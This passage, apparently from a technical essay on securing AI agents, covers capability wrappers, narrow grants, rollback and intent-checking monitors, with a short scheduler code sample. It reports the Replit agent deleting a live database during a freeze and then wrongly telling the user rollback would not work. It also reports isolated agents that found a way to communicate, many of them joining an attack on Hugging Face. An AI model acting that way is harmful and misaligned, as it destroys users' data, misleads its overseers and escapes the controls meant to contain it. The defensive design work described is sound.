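All these checks establish whether the agent may take an action, but not whether the action serves the purpose of the job. Snoeck argues in *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective* that this is the main risk with agents. He distinguishes the objective, which is what the user originally asked for, from the intent, which is what the agent has decided to do at a particular step. The intent changes as the agent learns more, so an action that the token permits may no longer serve the original objective.

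Snoeck's example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents this as Lemkin's claim, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of the cause.

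According to Snoeck, the agent had valid credentials and permission to write to the database. He accepts that the permissions were too broad, but says that agents sometimes need broad permissions to do their work. Although an agent repairing a live database does need them, this agent was working during a freeze. The freeze was a simple rule that a program could have enforced. If Lemkin had been able to switch off a caretaker in front of the live database, the deletion would have failed. One of the changes Replit announced afterwards, separating development databases from live ones, works on the same principle.

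Another of Snoeck's examples also supports using wrappers. His personal agent reads his private messages and notes to prepare him for meetings, while a team agent with the same tools reads only public channels and team meetings. Two facets could enforce that difference.

The objection is stronger in Alice's case. Her agent is allowed to send ten replies in one thread, and in one of them it might agree to a price she hasn't approved. Every check would still pass, because the thread is correct, the grant is in force and the count is below ten.

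### How far narrower grants help

Alice can prevent this particular mistake by giving the agent a narrower facet, which sends a fixed sentence with one of the times she has chosen:

```js
function makeScheduler(mailbox, threadId, times) {
  const allowed = [...times];
  return {
    propose(n) {
      const time = allowed[Number(n)];
      if (time === undefined) throw new Error("no such time");
      mailbox.reply(threadId, `Could we meet at ${time}?`);
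      return true;
    }
  };
}
```

The agent can now choose a poor time from the list, or ask too often if nothing limits the number of calls, but it can't mention a price. It also can't answer a participant who asks to meet by telephone. Alice has to handle that request herself, and she would have to do more of the job if the facet were narrower.

For actions that need free text, Alice can approve one exact message with a single-use grant, but a single use can still do harm, such as deleting a database. She therefore has to read what she approves, which she will do only if such requests are rare. *Delegation Rights* lists sensitive actions that would be a sensible place to start for deciding which actions need this approval, including irreversible payments, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions and the deletion of important data.

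Making actions reversible lets users undo some of the mistakes that get through. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data. Users should therefore get information about recovery from the service rather than the agent, and an agent that can change data should have no access to the backups. Rollback also discards good changes made since the last checkpoint, and it can't make a participant forget a price or a confidential document.

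These measures don't prevent some actions that are harmful only because they conflict with what Alice wanted. Preventing them requires interpreting her request, and *Authorization Is the Other Half of Executable Intent* says that work on turning intent into enforceable rules has barely begun. *Always-On Agents* describes one promising design, in which the user's stated intent can reduce the agent's permissions for a session but never add to them. If the system misunderstands Alice, it may refuse something useful, but it can't give the agent new access.

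Snoeck wants a check at each step that the agent's intent still serves the objective. He points out that someone watching a personal agent can stop it within seconds, but nobody is watching an autonomous agent. A second language model could do this check, but the same planted email or a shared memory might mislead both models. The second model should get Alice's instructions from a separate source, and it should be able to suspend a grant but not widen one.

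### Paths nobody wrapped

The other objection is that an agent may reach a resource by a route that has no wrapper. Wrappers depend on complete mediation, and the earlier advice about shells, browsers and shared folders closes only the routes somebody has thought of. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

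A better membrane around Alice's mailbox would not prevent something like this. The agents' operator needs to isolate the agents and test that isolation in advance, strictly limit network connections, and monitor the agents with software they can't alter. The operator also needs a way to stop all the agents at once without their cooperation. Small grants still help, because they limit the access an agent can bring with it if it finds an unexpected route.

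Alice can detect some unwrapped routes by comparing two logs. The mail company records every access to her mailbox, and her membrane records every call it forwards. After she excludes her own use and that of her other software, any access that appears only in the company's log came by an unwrapped route. She should then stop the agent's container and cancel the credentials the company's log shows for that access, because revoking the membrane would leave that route open.
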